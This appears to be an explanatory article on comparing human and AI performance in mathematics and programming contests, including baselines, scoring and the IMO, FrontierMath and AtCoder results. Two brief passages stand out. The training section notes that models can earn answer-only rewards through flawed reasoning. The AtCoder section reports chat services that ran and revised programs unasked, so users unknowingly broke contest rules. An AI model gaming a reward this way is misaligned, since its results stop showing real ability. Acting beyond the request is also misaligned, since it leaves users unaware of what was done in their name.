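# Tasks Where Humans Still Beat AI: How the List Shrinks and How the Gap Is Measured

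## What it means for people to beat AI at a task

Researchers compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with people by giving both the same work and scoring the results. AI systems now win a growing number of these comparisons. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey, lists image classification, English language understanding and broad academic knowledge among the tests on which the best systems have met or passed the human score. People still do better on other tasks, including some they find easy. In 2025 a Google system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's strongest school pupils. But as of early 2026, the best model that Stanford HAI lists for reading analog clocks got about half of them right, while people got about 90% right.

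This unevenness is usually called the *jagged frontier*, because the boundary of AI ability includes some very hard tasks and excludes some easy ones. Dell'Acqua and colleagues used the phrase in 2023 to describe the results of a field experiment in which AI help improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) builds on that experiment with an economic model in which a system can be very good on average but still hard to use well, because users cannot tell in advance where it is weak. For the same reason, a system's score on one task is poor evidence of how well it will do on a similar one.

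### Terms

A *task* is a piece of work whose result someone can judge, from a single exam question to a week of programming. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with one another or with people. The *human baseline* is the score that a stated group of people reached on the same tasks under stated conditions. The *human lead* is that baseline minus the best AI score on the same measure, so a negative lead means the AI system is ahead. The AI systems compared are usually *frontier models*, the most capable models at a given date. Some answer questions directly, and others work as *agents*, acting over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor.

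Most benchmarks consist of *checkable tasks*, whose results a program can quickly mark right or wrong. This keeps testing cheap but limits what the benchmarks cover. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) point out in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that many of the skills that make up competent language use have no good automatic measure, so benchmark builders tend to leave them out.

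A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this for 60 language benchmarks. It divides the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models by an estimate of the gap's standard error to get a ratio R, then computes exp(−R²), an index that approaches 1 as the leading models become indistinguishable. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks the index was 0.7 or higher, meaning that the gap was no more than about 0.6 of a standard error. The estimate treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100, which enlarges the standard error and gives more benchmarks a high index than the ordinary formula would. Saturation is separate from reaching human level, since models can pass the human baseline and still differ clearly from one another. Models can also bunch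 together far below a perfect score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation.

*Contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, inflates the model's scores. Declerck and colleagues cite BART, an older language model, whose accuracy on one set of web questions fell from 76% to below 2% on items where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in training. Test builders can also tilt the comparison toward humans through *adversarial filtering*, in which they keep only the questions that current models get wrong. Part of the human lead at release then comes from this selection.

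### One result, three verdicts

On a hypothetical benchmark of 100 questions, average people answer 60 correctly, a model answers 75, and experts answer 85. A panel of experts, which gets credit for every question that at least one member answers correctly, scores 100.

| Human baseline | Human score | Human lead over the model | Model score as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average people | 60 | −15 | 125% |
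| Experts | 85 | +10 | 88% |
| Panel, any member's success | 100 | +25 | 75% |

The model beats one baseline and trails two, so the headlines "AI surpasses humans" and "humans still lead" would both be defensible. The last column follows Stanford HAI's charts, which show each year's best model as a percentage of the human baseline.

The panel can score near 100 even if no member scores above 85. If three experts each miss 15 of 100 questions, and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same question only about 0.3 times in 100 (0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15). The model would gain just as much from repeated tries if its misses were also independent. Four tries would then leave it with fewer than one unsolved question.

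Chance also affects the scores. A score s, written as a fraction, has a standard error of roughly √(s(1−s)/n) on n questions. If each score comes from a single run, that is 4.3 points for the model and 3.6 for the experts, and the standard error of the difference is 5.6 points. A ten-point lead is less than twice that, so it might well be very small on another 100 questions of the same kind.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared people with AI in a math contest on March 30, 2025, the date given in its call for entrants, *FrontierMath competition*. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports the results. About forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts, in eight teams, had four and a half hours to solve 23 very hard problems. The average team solved 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from that spring, solved 22%, a lead of less than one problem.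 Together, the eight teams solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. If each team had had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, they would have solved about 81% between them, so the teams mostly failed on the same problems.

A human baseline for part of a benchmark does not transfer easily to the rest. Epoch AI tried to estimate human scores on the full benchmark by reweighting the results to match its different mix of difficulty, which gave 30% for the average team and 52% for the teams combined. But the same method predicted 37% for the model, which had scored 19% on the full set, so the organizers came to doubt the adjustment.

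Early results in chess and image recognition show how much the choice of human opponent matters. In chess, the baseline was the best player available and the measure was a head-to-head win, which IBM's Deep Blue achieved against world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In image recognition, the baseline became one person's error rate. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reported that one trained annotator mislabeled 5.1% of a sample of photographs and another mislabeled 12.0% of a different sample. GoogLeNet, a leading program, mislabeled 6.8% of the first sample and 5.8% of the second, so it did worse than the first annotator and better than the second. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error rate of 4.94% for a newer program, the first published figure below 5.1%, but warned that this did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.

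### Which people

"Human performance" can refer to the performance of almost anyone. In the Google DeepMind proposal *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) suggest recruiting a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Instead of using a single human score, they would report the percentage of the sample that a system outperforms, which shows the variation among people that an average hides. For the top of the range, they use the 99th percentile rather than the best individual because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

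Many benchmarks use the best individual among those recruited as the human baseline. For *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in designing experiments, researchers paid 24 people with directly relevant research experience. At least two of them attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Such a baseline tends to rise as more people are recruited, even if the later recruits are no more skilled. It helps show whether a good expert can still do better than AI, but it is a poor measure of how a typical expert would do.

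A group of people can solve nearly every task in a test even when many individual attempts fail. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62% of 13,405 recorded human attempts at ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, succeeded, yet essentially every task had some people who solved it. When the group is small, one careless or gifted participant can move the average. The human baseline for SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning, comes from only nine people.

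### Time, tools, pay and attempts

Allowing more time for a task can change whether people or AI score higher. *PaperBench* (2025) tests whether agents can replicate published machine-learning papers from scratch. For comparison, the researchers recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning, collected three attempts on each of four papers, and counted the best attempt on each. OpenAI's o1, a leading model when the work began, scored higher at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and the people were ahead after 24 hours of work. With a limit of a few hours, the model would have won. The setup also favored the people, because they could spread their hours over four weeks and only the best of the three attempts continued past the first week.

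Rules about tools vary just as much. The *PaperBench* participants could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so their results are a baseline for people with AI help. The FrontierMath teams could search the web and write code, but could not use generative AI. In *TasteVal*, people and AI systems worked with the same AI coding assistant, but the people had to design their experiments and interpret the results without AI, which isolates the skill under test fairly well. A ban on tools can handicap people. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which 21 physicians averaged 20% on a set of difficult published medical cases and an AI system reached at least 80%. The physicians were generalists and could not use search engines or consult colleagues, as doctors can in practice.

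Pay affects effort, though few studies measure by how much. Declerck and colleagues found that the human scores on a group of language tests came from people paid between $3.60 and $23.75 an hour, and suspect that the lowest rate partly explains a large machine lead. Epoch AI offered its contestants prizes of up to $1,000. *TasteVal* paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting.

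The number of attempts affects a machine's score, as it does a panel's. Researchers write *pass@k* for the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k tries. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that GPT-5 scored 29% with one try and 46% with 32. More tries would probably have added little, since Epoch AI ran the model another 100 times on each of ten unsolved problems and it solved none of them. A fair comparison would give the model eight tries against a panel of eight people and one try against a single person.

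### What the score measures

Accuracy is the most common measure, but a system with high accuracy can still be unreliable. Reliability can be measured with *pass^k*, the share of tasks that a system solves in all of k tries. A model with an independent 75% chance of answering each question correctly on each try would solve almost every question at least once in four tries, but only 32% of them all four times. This matters less for a proof that a program can check, where one success is enough, than for payroll, which has to be done correctly every month.

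Comparisons of speed and cost depend on which work is counted. Margondai and colleagues object to the claim that models do professional tasks about a hundred times faster and cheaper than people, because the figure covers only running the model, not the human work of specifying the task and checking the result. In a head-to-head comparison, judges choose between a person's work and a model's without knowing which is which. This suits work with no single right answer, such as essays or designs, but the outcome depends on the judges, who may disagree.

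Even accuracy scores are only meaningful if the answer key is sound. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, social situations and moral permissibility. On average, participants agreed with the official answers in only 69.7% of trials. On one benchmark, about whether a remark is supportive, they agreed less often than chance would predict. A model that matched that key perfectly would look superhuman even though it had only learned to answer as the benchmark's builders did. This is much less of a problem in mathematics or programming, where an answer is right or wrong whatever most people think.

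### How good published baselines are

Reviews of human baselines have found them weaker than the phrase "human performance" suggests. Declerck and colleagues examined SuperGLUE, a group of ten English-understanding tasks on which the best systems outscored people in six. On almost all of the tasks, the systems took the full test while people answered only a sample, often of 100 questions. In one case the sample was 3% of the test. For most tasks the human score was a majority vote among several workers, many of them from an online marketplace for small jobs, but for one it was an average of individual scores. Details of who these people were, and how many, were often missing. Declerck and colleagues concluded that the evidence showed neither that the systems were superhuman nor that people were still better.

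Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, had found similar omissions, including missing measures of how much participants differed from one another. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, audited the collection of human judgments in language research more broadly, covering 2,667 exercises from papers of 2018 to 2025. The papers stated how people were recruited in 90.4% of cases, but mentioned training in only 18.7% and language proficiency in 24.0%. Human baselines are a small part of that sample, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how baselines are reported. Some participants may also have had training that the papers didn't mention.

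Most of the recommended remedies are standard practice in experimental psychology. Cowley and colleagues ask researchers to allow for human limits such as fatigue and memory, give people and machines matching questions, and run a pilot first. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for reports to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had, or to explain why a human comparison would not be appropriate or feasible. Declerck and colleagues also recommend better training and pay, and publishing every individual answer so that readers can work out the average, best and combined scores themselves. Epoch AI published a spreadsheet of the results from its one-afternoon contest, which produced both the 19% and the 35% figures.

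## Competition mathematics

Large numbers of people take mathematics contests under fixed conditions, and the organizers of the biggest ones publish the scores. Other human baselines lack much of this. In 2021, AI models failed to solve more than nine in ten problems from American school contests. In July 2026, several AI systems earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

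### MATH and AIME

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from high school contests, with 5,000 reserved for testing. Every problem has a single final answer, such as 2/3, which a program can compare with the answer key. The best model, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on mathematics exercises, solved 6.9%, compared with 5.2% for the much larger GPT-3.

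For a human baseline, six university students each had an hour to solve 20 of the test problems by hand. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time IMO gold medalist solved 18, missing two through arithmetic slips. The other four solved between 13 and 18. The baseline is rough, with only six people and 20 problems, but even the lowest score, 40%, was 33 percentage points above the best model's.

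Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated from the effect of model size to estimate that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%. That was impractical, so they concluded that progress would require new methods. They also found that models did worse when they wrote out their steps before answering. Later models improved greatly by writing out their steps, and within a few years the best were near the maximum score. High school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, but by the end of 2025 AI systems were solving problems meant for top experts.

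The hardest problems in MATH come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and each year's new exam also serves as a benchmark. Entrants have three hours for 15 problems, and a typical entrant solves about a third of them. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so marking needs no judgment. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90% on the 2026 exam, according to LayerLens' *Claude Opus 4.7 on AIME 2026*. It ranked sixth of 13 models, most of which scored close to the maximum. One problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the order of the leading models means little.

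### Training on checkable answers

Automatic marking also gave developers a way to train models. The model writes many solutions to each problem in a large collection with known answers. The solutions differ because the model chooses each word partly at random. A program checks the final answers against the key, and the developers adjust the model to make the successful solutions more likely and the failed ones less likely. They then repeat the process with more problems. This is a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts instead of copying examples.

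In one common version, a correct solution gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The weight of each solution in the adjustment is its reward minus the average reward for that problem. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct solution gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems at many levels of difficulty, so that some are always hard for the model but still solvable.

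If only the final answer is checked, a solution can earn the reward by reaching the right answer through bad reasoning. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), avoids this by writing proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. It searches through possible proof steps until it has proved or disproved a statement, and each proof that passes the check reinforces the language model that guides the search.

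Too few formal proofs existed to train such a system, so the developers had another model translate about a million ordinary problems into Lean. According to Nature Asia (2025), this produced 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof also trained during the contest, generating and proving variations of the problems until it could solve the originals.

Mathematics suits this method because, unlike most subjects, it offers both easy marking and a nearly unlimited supply of problems. A program can mark millions of attempts with little computation, without running an experiment or asking for anyone's opinion, and a system can make new problems by varying existing ones.

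### The International Mathematical Olympiad

IMO contestants, who must be under 20, attempt six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. Chen (2026) explains in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that contestants have to give a rigorous proof with no logical errors or missing conditions, so a program cannot mark their work by comparing final answers.

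| Year | Contestants | Gold cutoff | AI system | AI score | Limit for the AI system | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 609 | 29 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 | None; up to three days | Two former IMO gold medalists |
| 2025 | 630 | 35 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 | Contest time | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | 630 | 35 | Experimental model (OpenAI) | 35 | Contest time | Three former IMO medalists |
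| 2026 | 666 | 29 | dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42 | Time limit for submission | IMO organizers |
| 2026 | 666 | 29 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 42 | Length of output | Three AI models, with human experts checking a sample |

The 2024 system finished one point below the gold-medal threshold, which 58 contestants reached. It did far better than the average contestant, who earned 38% of the points according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results*. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that chose that year's problems, graded its solutions. The system solved the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved, but neither of the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Contestants had to work faster and without help, whereas the system needed days for some problems and relied on people to translate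 them into formal language.

By 2025, translation was no longer necessary. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Google's model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI's model also worked without tools or internet access, according to a researcher quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Both models solved five of the six problems and scored exactly at the gold cutoff, which the top 11% of contestants reached. The strongest contestants still scored higher, with five earning full marks.

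Mathematicians disputed how fair this comparison was. *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, an article in Scientific American, pointed out that models often generate many solutions and submit the best, and compared this to several students working separately and then handing in only their strongest answer. Google's model explored several solutions at once, and its developers had given it a collection of good solutions and some hints about IMO problems. The IMO's graders confirmed that the proofs were correct, but its president, Gregor Dolinar, said the IMO could not validate the methods or the amount of computing used.

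Another concern was that companies could choose which results to publish. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* notes that there were no formal rules for AI participation in 2025, and that contestants who score zero on a problem still have the mark published. A company whose model did badly could say nothing. Anyone can test publicly available models, which provides a partial check. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* reports that the best public model released before the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved one problem when allowed four tries and got partway on others. Google's and OpenAI's unreleased systems did much better.

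Seven contestants, about 1% of the total, earned the full 42 marks in 2026. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that AI systems from Huawei and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) did too. Companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished. An investor who tried the problems on four other AI systems said they also scored 42.

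According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the model wrote four separate proofs for each problem without tools. Three AI models judged all 24 proofs correct, using marking guides that another model had written and Anthropic had checked against published solutions. Human experts then graded one proof per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each the full seven points. Because every proof passed, the score does not depend on picking the best of several tries, which answers the main objection to the 2025 results. However, the score still relies partly on AI graders, two of which were Anthropic's own models.

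AI thus caught up with the best contestants but could not pass them, because the maximum score is 42. Six problems are also a small sample of olympiad mathematics. *MathNet* (2026) draws on 30,676 problems from competitions in 47 countries, in 17 languages and some with diagrams. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 78.4% of MathNet's test problems and GPT-5 solved 69.3%. Those models predate the ones that earned full marks in July, but their scores show that a gold medal did not mean mastery of olympiad problems in general.

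### FrontierMath

Epoch AI built FrontierMath to stay difficult after contest problems became easy. Its problems are new and mostly private, and they range from olympiad level to current research, according to systems-analysis.ru. Most have an answer that a program can check. Keeping the problems private limits contamination, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark's creation, and its models are tested on it. The first tests used 2024 models such as OpenAI's o1-preview, and none reached 2%, according to downes.ca.

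The human baseline is 19%, the average team score in Epoch AI's March 2025 contest, just behind o4-mini's score. Team members could combine their knowledge, which matters when the problems span many branches of mathematics. With unlimited time instead of one afternoon, people could in principle reach 100%, because every problem has a known solution.

The human lead was therefore gone by spring 2025. By October, GPT-5's one-try score on the full benchmark was ten points above o4-mini's. No human team has a score on the full benchmark, so GPT-5's result cannot be compared directly with the teams' contest scores.

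Scores have also risen on newer research-level tests. ArxivMath takes its questions each month from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 90.8% of the 49 problems from June 2026 without tools. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 86.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 66.0%. The questions have short final answers, so a high score shows that a model can reach the results of research papers but not that it can write the proofs.

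### Unsolved problems

When models can solve most problems with known answers, researchers can still test them on unsolved ones. By July 2026, Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems contained 50 problems, all unsolved when they were chosen. Each comes with a *verifier*, a program that checks whether a proposed solution is correct. Models get four runs at each problem, with web search and a programming tool, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026). If the verifier accepts a solution, a mathematician must confirm it before it counts toward the benchmark's main chart.

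One of the problems was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a grid of +1s and −1s, with 668 rows and 668 columns, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. There are far too many possible grids to try one by one, but a program can easily check a proposed grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

A test made of unsolved problems has no human baseline. It also favors AI, because it contains only questions that people have failed to answer. This is the opposite of the bias that adversarial filtering creates. A model that solves one of these problems has done something people had not, but the share of problems it solves doesn't measure whether people or AI are better at mathematics overall.

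How impressive a solution is also depends on how hard people had already tried to find one. AI systems had solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős before Epoch AI released the first version of its benchmark, but it was unclear how much effort anyone had put into them. Epoch AI's fixed list of problems partly addresses this, because readers can see how many problems AI fails to solve, as well as the successes that make the news.

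It is clearer that people tried hard to solve the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, said it would be fair to say that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. The question is how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a rescaled grid gives more, roughly n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. The term C/log log n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

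In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton later showed that δ can be 0.014. Although this is small, the conjecture is false because δ does not shrink as n grows. The best known upper limit, from 1984, grows as n^(4/3), so the exact growth rate remains unknown.

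Erdős's grid can be described using the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The new proof uses more complicated number systems with richer symmetries, which produce many more pairs at distance one. Specialists in algebraic number theory knew these tools, but few had expected them to matter for a question about points on a plane. OpenAI was testing the model, a general-purpose one, on a collection of Erdős problems. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), called the proof the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself.

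Deciding who solved a problem is often harder than checking the solution. An Anthropic researcher reported a Hadamard matrix of order 668 in August 2026, crediting three people and Claude. Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by AI, but said it would change this if the team reported that people had contributed significantly to the main ideas. A day earlier, it had credited people with solving another problem on its list, about a group of symmetries called M23. They had also used AI, and one of them said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning.

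In September 2026, Epoch AI added the label "human + AI" for solutions in which AI was essential but did not work alone. These would previously have counted as human solutions, but Epoch AI suggests counting them as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories. The number of problems "solved by AI" can therefore rise even if AI's abilities don't change.

### What mathematicians report doing better

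According to accounts of these results, people still do several parts of the work. When OpenAI announced the unit distance proof, it wrote that people choose which problems matter, interpret the results and decide what to ask next. OpenAI staff had chosen the collection of problems, and the outside mathematicians' companion paper gave a much fuller explanation than the original proof. A coauthor of the M23 solution wrote that some of the most important decisions were mathematical judgments made by people. These statements describe how people and AI divided the work in particular projects, and none is based on a test in which both did the same job under the same conditions.

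Building new theory is another skill often credited to people. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) described even the most impressive AI results so far as applications of known techniques, and said that developing a new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step forward. The unit distance proof did use existing tools, but the number theorist Arul Shankar saw original and ingenious ideas in it, so whether a proof applies a technique or invents one is a matter of judgment. Epoch AI's list may eventually provide evidence of new theory, but only after mathematicians study how each solution works.

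The comparisons test only how well humans and AI solve problems that someone else has chosen. Testing how well they choose problems would require agreement about which ones are worth solving, and mathematicians disagree about that. Thomas Bloom, who helped select Epoch AI's list of problems, wrote in his comments for Epoch AI that tastes differ widely even among the list's editors, and that every mathematician will wonder why some of the problems are on it.

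## Programming contests and real software

Programming contests work much like mathematics contests. Everyone gets the same new problems and the same amount of time, and a program marks the answers. In July 2025, a person narrowly beat OpenAI's model in one of the hardest contests, the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. At the 2026 finals, OpenAI's system beat every human finalist in both divisions. Most paid programming, however, means changing existing software that other people will have to maintain, and it is much harder to tell whether people or AI systems are better at that.

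### The two AtCoder formats

AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, invited 24 people to its 2026 finals, twelve in each division, based on their 2025 contest results. The human baseline is therefore close to the best in the world and far above a typical professional programmer.

In the algorithm division, every problem has an exact answer, and contestants write a program that must find it quickly on every hidden test. Trying every possibility would usually take too long, so most of the work is finding a mathematical shortcut, and the code is often short. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems, A to E, worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. Contestants learn during the contest whether a solution is correct. A wrong attempt adds five minutes to their time, which is used only to break ties on points. Contestants had seven hours in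 2026, two more than the year before.

The heuristic division has a single problem, of a kind whose best possible answer no one can compute in a reasonable time. Planning the shortest routes for a large fleet of delivery vans is a typical example. Any valid answer scores something and better answers score more, so contestants spend their time improving a program that already works. They can submit a new version every five minutes. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), the ranking shown during the contest is provisional. AtCoder calculates the final score by running each contestant's last submission on new inputs, which guards against programs that do well only on familiar ones. The 2025 contest lasted ten hours. The 2026 contest took two days, with no submissions accepted overnight.

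### From second place to first

Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI entered only the heuristic division in 2025 because its models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division. The model worked without human help for ten hours and led for most of them. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, then overtook it. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the final scores as about 1.812 trillion points to 1.655 trillion, a margin of 9.5%. The model finished ahead of the other eleven finalists.

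The margin is hard to interpret because each heuristic problem has its own scoring formula, so 9.5% more points does not mean 9.5% more skill. The contest also had only one problem, so there is no way to tell how much the result would vary on another. The result does show that the model was already competitive with the strongest people at this kind of work.

The next major comparison came in September 2025 at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where university teams of three share one computer for five hours. The final scoreboard from ICPC (2025) lists 139 teams and 12 problems. St. Petersburg State University won with 11 problems solved, finishing the last one two minutes before the end. No team solved problem C, and only two solved problem G.

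OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. Willison (2025) quotes the company's account, in which GPT-5 solved 11 and an experimental model solved the last and hardest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 in a combined time of 677 minutes, which Google DeepMind (2025) said would have put it in second place. That matches the scoreboard, where only one team solved more than 10 problems and the faster of the two teams that solved exactly 10 took 1,116 minutes, including penalties for wrong attempts.

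The organizers of the 2026 AtCoder finals chose a heuristic problem that they expected to suit people, Understanding AI reports, but OpenAI's system still won easily. Dębiak, the one person who had beaten OpenAI's model a year earlier, guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score, though he stressed that this was hard to estimate. He is not among the twelve finalists listed in AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026), so the system did not compete against him.

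The algorithm final is easier to assess because the scores have a fixed maximum. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), OpenAI's system solved all five problems for 8,300 points, and the best human finalist, tour1st, scored 4,300. No human solved C or E, so none solved more than three problems. These figures agree with AtCoder's point values, which total 8,300 for all five problems and 4,300 for A, B and D, the three tour1st must have solved.

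Different problems were hard for the system and for the people. The system solved A, B and C quickly, although no finalist solved C. It then took about three hours and several failed attempts to solve D, which at least one person also solved. Borys Minaiev, an OpenAI researcher and former ICPC world champion, said D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen, and that six months earlier the system could not have solved most of the set.

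| Contest | Time allowed | Best human result | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | 10 hours | 1.812 trillion points | 1.655 trillion points |
| ICPC World Finals, 2025 | 5 hours | 11 of 12 problems | 12 of 12 problems |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2026 | Two days | Second to the AI system | First by a wide margin |
| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | 7 hours | 4,300 of 8,300 points | 8,300 of 8,300 points |
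| International Olympiad in Informatics, 2026 | Contest time | 498.27 of 600 points | 535.4 of 600 points |

The last row covers the programming counterpart of the mathematics olympiad, which is also for school pupils. OpenAI's entry ranked in the 49th percentile in 2024 and the 98th in 2025, when only five of the 330 human contestants beat it. In 2026, a different system, built on Nvidia's Nemotron models, outscored every contestant. OpenAI was therefore not the only developer whose system could beat the best people in a contest of this kind.

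### What a live contest controls for

Live contests avoid several weaknesses of ordinary benchmarks. The problems are new, so they can't have been in a model's training data, though the model may have practiced on thousands of similar ones. The organizers write the problems and run the tests, so a developer has no influence over the marking, even when it sponsors the event, as OpenAI did at AtCoder. A company that announces its entry beforehand also can't keep quiet about a bad result, whereas companies could at the 2025 mathematics olympiad.

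Even with equal time, an AI system has an advantage because it can work on several ideas at once, as Google's did at the mathematics olympiad. According to Minaiev, OpenAI's 2026 entry combined a model about as capable as GPT-5.6 with software that let it use more computing on each problem. OpenAI's ICPC entry also used several models, whereas the students couldn't choose the size of their team.

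*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) gives some idea of how much the extra computing matters. A small Nemotron model scored 130 points on the 2025 informatics olympiad. Training on 22,000 problems raised its score to 291. Repeatedly writing, evaluating and revising solutions then raised it to 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. This last step added slightly more points than the training did. The larger system that beat the 2026 contestants had the same limits as they did on time, internet access and submissions, but those limits don't restrict how many solutions a system can write and discard before it submits one.

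Contest reports rarely give the cost of the AI's computing. One exception is the report on a regular AtCoder heuristic contest, which an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won against 804 people using $1,300 worth of computing. That is a lot to spend on a contest entry but could be very cheap for a company that needs a better delivery schedule.

### Does adding a person lower the result?

Some observers went further and concluded from the 2026 heuristic final that an AI system now does better alone than with a person helping. The finalists lost even though they could reportedly have AI models write the code for their ideas, which should have limited the effect of slow typing and bugs.

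A proper test would compare a model working alone with a person using the same model, with equal time and computing. If the second score were lower, the person would have made things worse. The 2026 final instead compared OpenAI's own system, which worked alone and developed its own ideas, with people who had AI help for only part of the job. The gap between them combines the effect of human involvement with the effects of a different model, more computing and tighter rules, and we can't separate these effects using the result. The algorithm final is even less useful, because AtCoder bans generative AI in its regular contests of that type. If the final followed the same rule, no human-AI teams took part.

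A person working with a strong AI system could do better or worse than the system alone. Someone who doesn't intervene should do about as well as the system. They could do worse by overruling it when it is right or slowing it down to check its work, and both are plausible in a ten-hour contest. But they might also notice that the system has spent hours on a bad approach, which is how people used to help in these contests.

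AtCoder's changing rules offer some indirect evidence. In June 2025, AtCoder (2025) let people in its regular heuristic contests ask AI for strategies as well as code. It prohibited only automated methods that generate many candidate programs and keep the best, because money could then decide the result. By July 2026, this ban had become hard to enforce. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) explains that some ordinary chat services, given a standard prompt, would run a program, improve it and run it again without being asked. Users could not easily tell what a service was doing, so they could break the rule without knowing it.

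AtCoder then banned generative AI from its short heuristic contests starting on August 29, 2026, with exceptions for translation and simple code completion. The company wrote in its *Survey on Participation Divisions for Long-Term AHCs* (2026) that expensive AI plans already left people relatively little room to contribute their own ideas. This suggests that the human contribution in short contests was approaching zero, but not that it had become negative. The remark is the organizers' impression and isn't based on measurements.

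For long contests, AtCoder proposed two divisions, one for people using AI and one for people working without it. Both would get the same problem and share a results page, so comparing them would show how much AI adds to a person's score. The proposed rules exclude fully automated entries, so the results could not be used to measure how much a person adds to an AI system's score.

### Contests designed for people with agents

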